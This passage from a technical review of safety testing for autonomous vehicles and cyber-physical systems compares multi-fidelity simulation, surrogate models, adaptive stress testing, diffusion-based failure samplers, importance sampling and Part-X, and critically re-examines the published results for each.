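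*SimFusion* provides evidence on whether this hope is justified. Sorokin and colleagues ran each of 592 scenarios in two simulators. Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, ran in CARLA and in a simple simulator that gives it the true positions of obstacles. FrenetiX, a motion planner, ran in BeamNG.tech, which models how vehicles bend and crumple, and in CommonRoad, a two-dimensional simulator. The pass-or-fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these matches were scenarios that were safe in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both.

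For Autoware Mini, 6.5% of the cheap simulator's failures also occurred in the expensive one, and 11.3% of the expensive simulator's failures also occurred in the cheap one. For FrenetiX, the figures were 9.3% and 25.4%. These percentages conflict with the agreement rates. They imply about 62% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78% for FrenetiX, so the labels were probably swapped somewhere. The paper also describes missed failures as more common than false alarms, but the percentages imply the opposite. On any of these readings, the cheap simulator missed at least about three quarters of the expensive one's failures.

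This result is discouraging for the two-stage search but doesn't test it directly. Sorokin and colleagues counted a failure as shared only if exactly the same scenario failed in both simulators, whereas a local search needs only a failure nearby. For example, a scenario that causes no collision in the second simulator might cause one if the pedestrian started half a metre further away.

The problem was worse in a scenario where a slower car cuts in ahead of Autoware Mini. Six searches in the cheap simulator ran 3,675 tests without producing a failure that was confirmed in CARLA, while searches in CARLA alone found an average of 129 failures per run. A tester who took seeds only from the cheap simulator would have had no confirmed failure to start from.

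### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

Sorokin and colleagues' own method chooses a simulator for each scenario instead of using failures from the cheap simulator as seeds. They first run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier that uses a scenario's settings, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, to predict whether the two verdicts will match. A genetic search then generates new scenarios. Each one runs in the cheap simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 0.8, and in the expensive one otherwise.

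They compared this with a search that used only the expensive simulator and with one that skipped a simulation when a trained model could confidently predict its result. Each method had the same time limit and six runs per scenario. The table shows the average number of failures that the expensive simulator confirmed per run.

| Scenario | Expensive simulator only | Prediction model | Choosing between simulators |
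|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, searches that chose between the simulators found 2.1 times as many failures as searches that used only the expensive one, with 31% fewer tests in the expensive simulator. Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier, but their control experiment, which chose the simulator at random, suggests that the classifier explains only part of it. The classifier's advantage over random choice was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. For the lane change, this implies about 36 failures per run with random choice, still more than twice the 16 found with the expensive simulator alone.

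Collecting the training data also takes time. For Autoware Mini, it took 7.4 hours, longer than a three-hour search. Spreading those hours over six searches for the braking scenario raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. A tester who ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the expensive simulator alone, but the method is faster from the second search on.

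Moving only the failures found in the cheap simulator also misses some that occur in the expensive one. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the cheap simulator in the expensive one, and 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% in the lane change.

### Correcting the cheap result

*SimFusion* treats the cheap simulator as either right or wrong about a scenario. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (August 2026) instead uses the cheap system's result to adjust an estimate. The cheap system (the proxy) may be a simulator, and the expensive one (the target) may be a physical robot. A neural network learns from the few available target tests to predict how severe a failure each scenario would cause.

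To judge a candidate, the method looks at scenarios near it. Suppose the network predicts an average severity of 0.60 for ten of them, and the proxy gives the same ten an average of 0.40. The tester then runs the proxy on 90 more nearby scenarios, which average 0.50. The first ten were evidently milder than usual for this neighbourhood, so the prediction of 0.60 is probably too low. The corrected estimate is

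0.60 + β × (0.50 − 0.40),

where β grows with how closely the predictions and the proxy's results vary together. If β is 0.8, the estimate is 0.68. If the proxy's results are unrelated to the predictions, β is zero and the estimate stays at 0.60, so a useless proxy does little harm.

The benefit depends on how strongly the predictions correlate with the proxy results. With ten predictions and 90 extra proxy results, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the estimate by 22.5%, while a correlation of 0.15 reduces it by only 2%. The correction reduces random error but can't remove a bias in the network. If the network's training data contained no examples of a certain kind of target failure and it predicts that those cases are safe, the proxy corrects that prediction only slightly.

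The method also avoids testing the same failure repeatedly. It first shortlists scenarios that are far from those already tested or lie between known groups. It then clusters the shortlisted scenarios with high estimated severity and tests one from each cluster.

The researchers tried it on four tasks:

- For motion planning on recorded drives, the proxy replays the drive and the target lets the planner control the car.
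- For a robot arm that picks up a drink can, proxy and target are two simulated scenes that look different.
- For a four-legged robot that follows speed commands, the proxy is a simulation and the target is the physical robot.
- For vehicle detection, the proxy uses synthetic copies of real road images.

The paper claims that its method finds up to twice as many failures as the other methods, but the gains in its published tables are smaller. On the recorded drives, 32% of the method's tests were failures, compared with 27% for BAMS, the next-best method in the table, and 23% for random sampling. On the four-legged robot, 60% of the method's tests were failures, compared with 50% for BAMS, but there were only two runs of 30 tests each. The clearest gain on the robot was in severe failures, which made up 20% of the method's tests and none of BAMS's.

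On the recorded drives, where the correlation was about 0.15, the method found slightly more failures without the proxy (35% instead of 32%), but they were less varied. In vehicle detection, where the correlation was about 0.5, the proxy raised the figure from 17% to 24%. A tester should therefore measure the correlation on a small set of paired tests before running the proxy thousands of times.

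### Building a cheap model from the expensive one

Some systems have no cheap simulator. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, worked with a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate a day in orbit. Their tool, ARIsTEO, builds a fast approximation, called a surrogate, and corrects it whenever it predicts a failure that doesn't happen:

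1. Run the real model once and record its inputs and outputs.
2. Fit a set of equations to the recording. In a simple version, each output is a weighted sum of recent outputs and inputs.
3. Search the surrogate for an input that violates the requirement.
4. Run that input on the real model. If the violation is real, stop. Otherwise, add the new recording to the data, fit the equations again and return to step 3.

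One run can be enough to begin with because it contains many measurements. A single day of the satellite's operation provides about 2.8 million.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches the real model directly, on five small models with 100 repetitions. They report that ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations, but this is the difference in percentage points between average success rates of about 48% for ARIsTEO and 24% for S-TaLiRo. The gain came from three of the models. Neither tool succeeded often on the other two, both of a heating system.

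They also report 31.3% less time, a figure they calculated rather than measured. The small models run too quickly to benefit from a surrogate, so they converted search rounds into hours using timings from the satellite model. On that model, a round of ARIsTEO after the first took 18% longer than a round of S-TaLiRo because of the work on the surrogate.

On the satellite, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements in about four hours each, while S-TaLiRo found none for the two strictest requirements in the same time. The comparison is weak because a direct search can run only two or three simulations in four hours, and each tool ran only twice per setting. ARIsTEO succeeded in its first round every time, so the satellite study did not test the refinement.

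Results from the 2026 falsification competition were more mixed. According to Khandait and colleagues, ARIsTEO used a linear surrogate. Where teams chose their own input format, it found inputs that violated a requirement about fourth gear in all ten runs, while random testing did so in three. On two requirements that link engine speed to car speed, random testing succeeded in all ten runs and ARIsTEO in none. A likely reason is that linear equations poorly describe a car that changes gear.

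The refinement also corrects only false alarms. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that an input is safe, the search may never run that input on the real model and reveal the error. A tester can guard against this by running the real model on some of the inputs predicted to be safe. If a fifth of them actually cause failures, as in *SimFusion*'s braking sample, testing 14 at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one failure.

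## Failures that a local search misses

A local search that starts from a collision with a pedestrian may return hundreds of versions of that collision without revealing that the same car also runs into vehicles that cut in ahead of it. The failures it returns don't show which others it missed. A whole-space search can also miss failures, because a learned policy may keep returning to the first ones it finds.

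### How one kind of failure hides another

Suppose a system has two kinds of failure. The most likely failure of kind A has a log-probability of −50, and the most likely of kind B has −60. AST ranks failures by likelihood, so a version of A can be up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than the most likely A and still rank above every B. There will usually be many such versions, because many small changes to the disturbances still end in a collision. A tester who asks for the 100 most likely failures will probably get only kind A.

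In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (2023), Lipkis and Agogino attribute this narrowing to how AST defines its goal, whichever learning algorithm a tester uses. They argue that with enough training, the top failures are all minor variations of the best one. They add that even a perfectly trained policy leads from each starting state to only one kind of failure, the most likely one from that state. If B is not the most likely failure from any starting state, the policy never produces it.

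The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of safety. Five hundred collisions may share one cause that an engineer can repair in a day, so they can reveal fewer faults than three collisions with separate causes. Once a search has settled on one kind of failure, the count depends mostly on how long the tester runs it.

### Rewarding variety

An early remedy was to reward the search for failures unlike those it had already found. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, used a crosswalk scene in which two cars approach, one behind the other, while a pedestrian crosses from each side. A failure occurs when the lead car and a pedestrian, or the two cars, come too close. They replaced AST's usual reward of zero for reaching a failure with a bonus:

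(γ/μ) × (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_μ).

Each D is the distance between the new failure and one the search has already found, μ is the number of earlier failures in the comparison, and γ sets the size of the bonus. To compare two paths of different lengths, the researchers cut each into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between the centres of matching segments.

The table shows the 25 failures that tree search returned with each reward, after the same number of iterations.

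| Kind of failure | Usual reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

None of the 25 failures found with the usual reward suggested a repair, but ten of those found with the bonus did. In the failures found with the usual reward, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. The table covers only one set of failures per reward, so it doesn't show how much the mix varies between runs. *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2019) also reports more varied failures from tree search with an altered reward.

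The formula's weakness is that it averages over all earlier failures. Suppose the list holds 24 failures of kind A and one of kind B, and all kinds are equally far apart. A second copy of B is far from 24 of the 25, so it gets 96% of the bonus that a new kind would get. The search may then alternate between two kinds and never look for a third. Using the distance to the nearest earlier failure would avoid this, since a copy of B would get almost no bonus. If γ is too large, the bonus outweighs the penalty for unlikely disturbances, and the search returns failures that are unusual mainly because they are implausible.

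Corso and colleagues separately tried counting a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a set share of the rollout. The car was not at fault in most collisions under the usual reward, but under the changed reward it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the steps in most collisions. They left combining the two changes for later work.

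### Imitating the whole range of failures

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) presents a method that tries to generate failures in the proportions in which they would occur under p, rather than searching for a single best failure. Less likely kinds of failure should then still appear, but less often.

It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, the tester takes a list of disturbances and adds random numbers to it in small steps until nothing of the original remains. The network learns to reverse each step, so it can then turn random numbers into a new list of disturbances that resembles the training data. Each training example also includes its robustness value, so the tester can use the network to generate lists that bring the value down to zero.

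At first there may be no failures to learn from, so the tester trains the network in rounds. The tester draws disturbances from p, simulates them, trains the network on the most dangerous rollouts, and uses it to generate the next batch. As the batches get more dangerous, the threshold for keeping a rollout gets stricter.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared more than 1,000 generated samples per scenario with failures from random sampling. The diffusion model reached a coverage of 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method generated no failures. The diffusion model missed a few rare trajectories in which a vehicle steered abnormally after a collision. But this kind of coverage score accounts only for failures common enough for random sampling to find. A kind of failure that occurs once in ten million rollouts will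 probably be absent from the comparison set, in which case missing it does not lower a model's score.

Diffusion models can also miss the less common kinds of failure. Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, studied a car that enters a four-way intersection from the south while a second vehicle arrives from any of the four branches. They first trained one model on all four cases. Failures were much more frequent when the second vehicle came from the north. These failures soon dominated the training data, so the model overlooked those involving the other branches.

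Keeping only the most dangerous rollouts can easily produce such an imbalance. Suppose a tester simulates 250 rollouts for each of four branches and keeps the most dangerous 300 of the 1,000. If the northern rollouts are all closer to a collision than the rest, the 300 will include all 250 of them and only 50 from the other three branches combined.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem by training a separate model for each branch. This works when the tester knows in advance how to divide the scenarios. But two kinds of failure on the same branch can still compete, and the tester cannot train a separate model for an unforeseen kind of failure.

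### Two searches on a commercial truck

The table compares AST with diffusion-based sampling in Warner and colleagues' July 2026 truck study, where noise distorts the measured position of a vehicle that cuts in ahead. The last row is calculated from the published running times, at a price of $1.20 per hour of computing.

| | Random sampling | AST | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
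| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Share of test runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision in testing | undefined | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of a collision | undefined | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost of training and testing | $31 | $17 | $20 |

AST looks 22 times cheaper per collision, but its collisions repeat a single pattern, while the diffusion model's are more varied.

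The collision rate depends heavily on the search settings. Before the main experiment, the researchers tried 15 settings of AST on the same scenario, with the same truck and planner and 300 training runs each. The collision rate ranged from 3% to 100%. Raising the learning rate, which controls how much the policy changes after each batch, from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the collision rate from 96% to 3%. But the setting with the higher learning rate found the most likely collisions of all 15, with an average log-probability of −1,186, so a tester who chose settings by collision rate would have rejected it.

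The cost per distinct kind of failure is a better measure than the cost per collision, because an engineer learns very little from another copy of a known collision. If AST found only one kind, its cost per kind was $17. The diffusion model cost $20 in total, so it was cheaper per kind if it found at least two. Warner and colleagues call its collisions diverse but don't count the kinds. The table also leaves out the 4,500 runs used to choose AST's settings, which would have taken about 40 hours and cost $48 at the speed of the main training. With those runs included, the diffusion model would be cheaper per kind even if all its collisions were of one kind, although a tester could reuse AST's settings in other scenarios.

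The trained AST policy still caused a crash in every run after the researchers moved the cut-in point by five metres, so it could serve as a regression test for a repaired planner. But those crashes show how far a known weakness extends rather than revealing a new one.

### Eigenfailures

Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis to 300 of the AST collisions to find out what the collisions had in common. This method looks for a few patterns that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce most of the variation in the data. Here each pattern describes how the position errors rise and fall over time. The researchers grouped the patterns into three clusters and converted each cluster back into a list of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". When they replayed these lists, the truck crashed in every scenario they tested.

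An engineer can study three lists much more easily than 300. The largest values in the patterns show that the errors mattered most just before the collision. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. However, the summary is far from complete, since three patterns explained only 40% of the variation in the errors along the road.

The clustering method divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, even if all the collisions have the same cause, so getting three clusters doesn't prove that there are three kinds of failure. The tester could check by repairing the planner against one eigenfailure and seeing whether the other two still cause a crash.

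The eigenfailures also showed that AST's results included an unnecessary step. The vehicle had to appear too far to the left for the truck to hit it, but AST first made it appear too far to the right. Hill climbing could probably remove that step.

### Collisions the truck could not avoid

The researchers classed a collision as unavoidable if the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared to prevent it. By that standard, five of the diffusion model's nine collisions were avoidable, at a testing cost of about 93 cents each. The study gives no such breakdown for AST, so the two methods can't be compared on cost per avoidable collision.

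A collision labelled "unavoidable" may have been avoidable earlier in the rollout. The braking a truck needs rises as the gap closes, so a truck that reacts too late can reach a point where no braking would be enough. On average, the required braking crossed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision fell below the warning level of 1.5 seconds 2.24 seconds before impact. A better planner might have used the two seconds in between to avoid the collision. An engineer should therefore replay the earlier part of the rollout before dismissing such a collision.

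The diffusion model's test runs also contained ten near misses. A local search could start from each, and some may lead to kinds of collision that the nine do not include.

### Why these are not accident rates

To turn AST's 94.6% into an accident rate, a tester would need to know how often a real sensor would produce the chosen noise, how often vehicles cut in like this per mile, and how closely the simulated truck's behaviour matches the real one's. The study measures none of these. Even the upper limit from the random runs applies only to this scenario with the worst permitted sensor.

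Readers cannot work out the missing rate from the average log-probability. Lipkis and Agogino warn that people may misread such a number as a sign of exceptionally low risk. A log-probability of −2,870 corresponds to a probability density with more than 1,200 zeros after the decimal point, but that density is for one exact list of errors and depends on the units. If the researchers had measured the errors in centimetres instead of metres, the log-probability would have fallen by 4.6 for every number in the list. The density also does not reflect how many similar lists cause the same crash. Comparisons between rollouts of different lengths are unreliable too, because the sum stops at the collision and so has fewer terms in a shorter rollout.

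### Correcting a biased sample

Importance sampling can give a valid estimate of the probability of failure from deliberately chosen failures, provided that the search covers all failures. Suppose failures of kind A occur in one rollout in 10,000 under p, and failures of kind B in two. A tester samples around a known A and gets a collision in 500 of 1,000 runs. The raw rate of 50% is far too high because this sampling makes each A 5,000 times more common than it is under p. Each collision therefore gets a weight of 1/5,000. The weighted collisions add up to 0.1, which divided by 1,000 runs gives one in 10,000, the correct probability of A.

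The true total is three in 10,000, but the sample contains no instances of B to weight. More runs around A will only make the tester more confident in a figure that is a third of the true one.

Importance sampling is attractive because random sampling takes so long. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues note in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) that estimating a small probability f with a relative error of ε takes about 1/(f × ε²) random runs. If the failure probability f is one in 10,000 and ε is 10%, that is a million runs, or about a year and a half in the truck simulator.

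The ideal sampler would draw only failures, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight would then equal the total failure probability, so a single run would give the exact answer. But building this sampler requires already knowing that probability. O'Kelly and colleagues approximated it with the cross-entropy method for six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway, where the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. They learned the behaviour of the surrounding drivers from recorded traffic, which makes their estimate easier to relate to real roads than one based on an assumed noise model.

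### A failure on each side of the runway

Lipkis and Agogino tested their version on a problem whose exact failure probability is known. A small aircraft drifts towards a runway in gusty wind and makes no corrections. It fails if it lands too far to the left or right of the centre line, which has a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Random sampling would need about 2.5 trillion landings to produce one failure. Lipkis and Agogino trained an AST policy on 25,000 landings, sampled another ten million around that policy, and weighted the results. Their estimate was 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19% too low but within the expected random error.

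The policy had learned to push the aircraft left or right depending on its position, so the sample included both kinds of failure. If the tester had sampled around a single landing on the left, the estimate would almost certainly have been about 2.0 × 10⁻¹³, half the true value, and nothing in the calculation would have shown the error. The method is still valid in theory, because a bell curve centred on the left gives every landing some chance, but the chance of a landing on the right is less than one in 10⁴⁷, so in practice ten million landings would never include one.

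When the tester knows several failures, Lipkis and Agogino recommend picking one at random for each rollout and sampling around it. Averaging the failures first would be a mistake. For example, strong winds from the left and right average out to calm air, in which the aircraft lands safely.

They also draw some disturbances from p instead of the shifted distribution, to keep the weights from growing too large. In their experiment, they did this with a probability of 5% at each step, which limits the weight to 20 per step. Over ten steps, the limit is 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, so a single rollout can still distort the result. If the tester instead draws 5% of whole rollouts from p, no weight can exceed 20. This also offers some protection against missed failures. Out of 100,000 rollouts, 5,000 would be drawn from p, and on average one of those would be a failure of kind B. It offers no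 protection against missing a failure as rare as the bad landing.

Lipkis and Agogino consistently found that estimates from a poorly trained policy are also too low. A manufacturer who reports only the weighted estimate would therefore tend to make the system look safer than it is. Lipkis and Agogino suggest treating such an estimate as a lower limit and using random sampling to get a separate upper limit.

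### Checking the rest of the space

Part-X, one of the tools in the falsification competition, tries to estimate what remains after a search. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, start from the observation that an engineer wants to know about every failing region, however mild the failures in it. An ordinary optimiser abandons a mild region once it has found a worse one. Part-X divides the input space instead:

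1. Sample some inputs in each region and fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness value between the samples and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. Label a region safe if the model is confident that the value is positive throughout, and failing if it is confident that the value is negative throughout.
3. Cut every unlabelled region into equal parts and repeat.
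4. Keep taking a few samples in the labelled regions, mostly where the model gives failure the highest probability, and withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.

The process ends when the budget runs out, or when every region either has a label or is too small to split. The tester then adds up the volumes of the failing regions. Each region has its own model, so a sudden jump in the robustness value in one region doesn't distort the predictions in others.

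In the competition, Part-X could use up to 2,000 simulations per run. It took at least 20 samples in each unlabelled region, plus 20 more aimed at low robustness values. The table shows some of its results from the 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues, who reused the 2025 results because the benchmarks had not changed. All four rows use the fixed input format. CC4 requires the gap between the last two of the five cars to keep returning to at least 8 and stay there for five seconds.

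| Requirement | Part-X successes in 10 runs | Part-X's 95% bounds on the failing share | ForeSee successes | Random successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT2 | 10 | 11.6% to 27.7% | 7 | 10 |
| AT1 | 10 | 0% to 0.06% | 8 | 0 |
| CCx | 10 | 0% to 0% | 10 | 6 |
| CC4 | 0 | 0% to 0% | 8 | 0 |

Part-X searched very well on AT1, where it needed 31 simulations on average and ForeSee needed 473, but its bounds on the failing share are less convincing. On CCx, it gave an upper bound of zero even though it found violations in all ten runs. Random testing found a violation there about once in 1,400 simulations, which suggests a share of roughly 0.07%. On CC4, Part-X found no violations and again gave an upper bound of zero, although ForeSee found violations in eight runs. Part-X also found none in a model of an F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system and gave an upper bound of zero, although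 four other searches found a violation in every run.

Khandait and colleagues don't analyse these bounds in depth, but the size of the space probably explains them. An input for the chasing cars has 40 numbers, and cutting each range in half once gives about a trillion boxes. With 2,000 simulations and at least 20 per region, Part-X can model only about 100 regions. A region that large may contain some failures but be mostly safe, so the model never predicts with confidence that all of it fails, and those failures add nothing to the total. The crosswalk, with 300 numbers, would be harder still.

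The bounds therefore hold only if the statistical model fits, which is doubtful when a few samples represent a huge region. They also describe a share of the input space rather than a failure probability.

Even so, Part-X can help a tester who relies on local search. Pedrielli and colleagues explain that it can process samples from another tool without running new simulations. The tester could give it all the rollouts from a local search, with each described by a few numbers, such as starting positions and speeds. Regions with too few samples to fit a model would remain unlabelled, and the next wide search could begin there.

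### Dividing a budget

A tester who wants different kinds of failure needs both ways of searching. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Reserve part of the budget for random rollouts from p, which are needed for an upper limit on the failure probability.
2. Run many short wide searches from different starting states and random seeds. Stop each one soon after its first confirmed failure.
3. Group the failures by kind, using a threshold chosen beforehand.
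4. Run a local search from one failure of each new kind, to make it more likely and to find which disturbances matter.
5. When the local searches yield nothing new, return to step 2, with a penalty for failures close to those already found.

Suppose that a system has three kinds of failure, and that a wide search ends in kind A 90% of the time, in B 9% and in C 1%. Finding C takes 100 starts on average, but 37% of testers will still not have found it after 100. A tester needs 299 starts to be 95% sure of finding it. A tester who stops after ten starts has about a one in three chance of seeing only A, and might easily conclude that A is the system's only kind of failure.

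Keeping the wide searches short and refining only selected failures makes this many starts practical. If a wide search and a local search each take 50,000 simulation steps, 100 wide searches take 5 million. Refining every failure would double that, and 90 of the local searches would be on A. Refining one failure of each kind adds only 150,000 steps.

The total is still large in an expensive simulator. Training AST on the truck took nine hours and cost about $11 in computing, so 100 such starts would take 37 days on one machine and cost almost $1,100. That cost is modest for a truck manufacturer, which can also run the starts in parallel. Stopping each search at its first failure would reduce the cost.

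The penalty in step 5 can save most of these starts. If it keeps the search away from A entirely, and the search reaches B and C in the same proportion as before, the chance of reaching C rises from 1% to 10% and the expected number of further starts falls to ten. But a penalty based on paths can also make the search miss a fault. A fault in the braking software and a fault in the pedestrian detector may produce almost the same path on the road, so once the search had found one, the penalty would steer it away from the other. Some starts are therefore worth running without the penalty.

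The results also help a tester decide when to stop. The tester can estimate the chance that the next start finds a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of starts, a standard statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. If 100 starts without a penalty found A 90 times, B nine times and C once, the estimate is 1%, so the next new kind would take about 100 more starts. If every kind has turned up at least twice, the estimate is zero. Any remaining kinds are then probably hard for this search to reach, and trying a different search method is more worthwhile than running another hundred starts.
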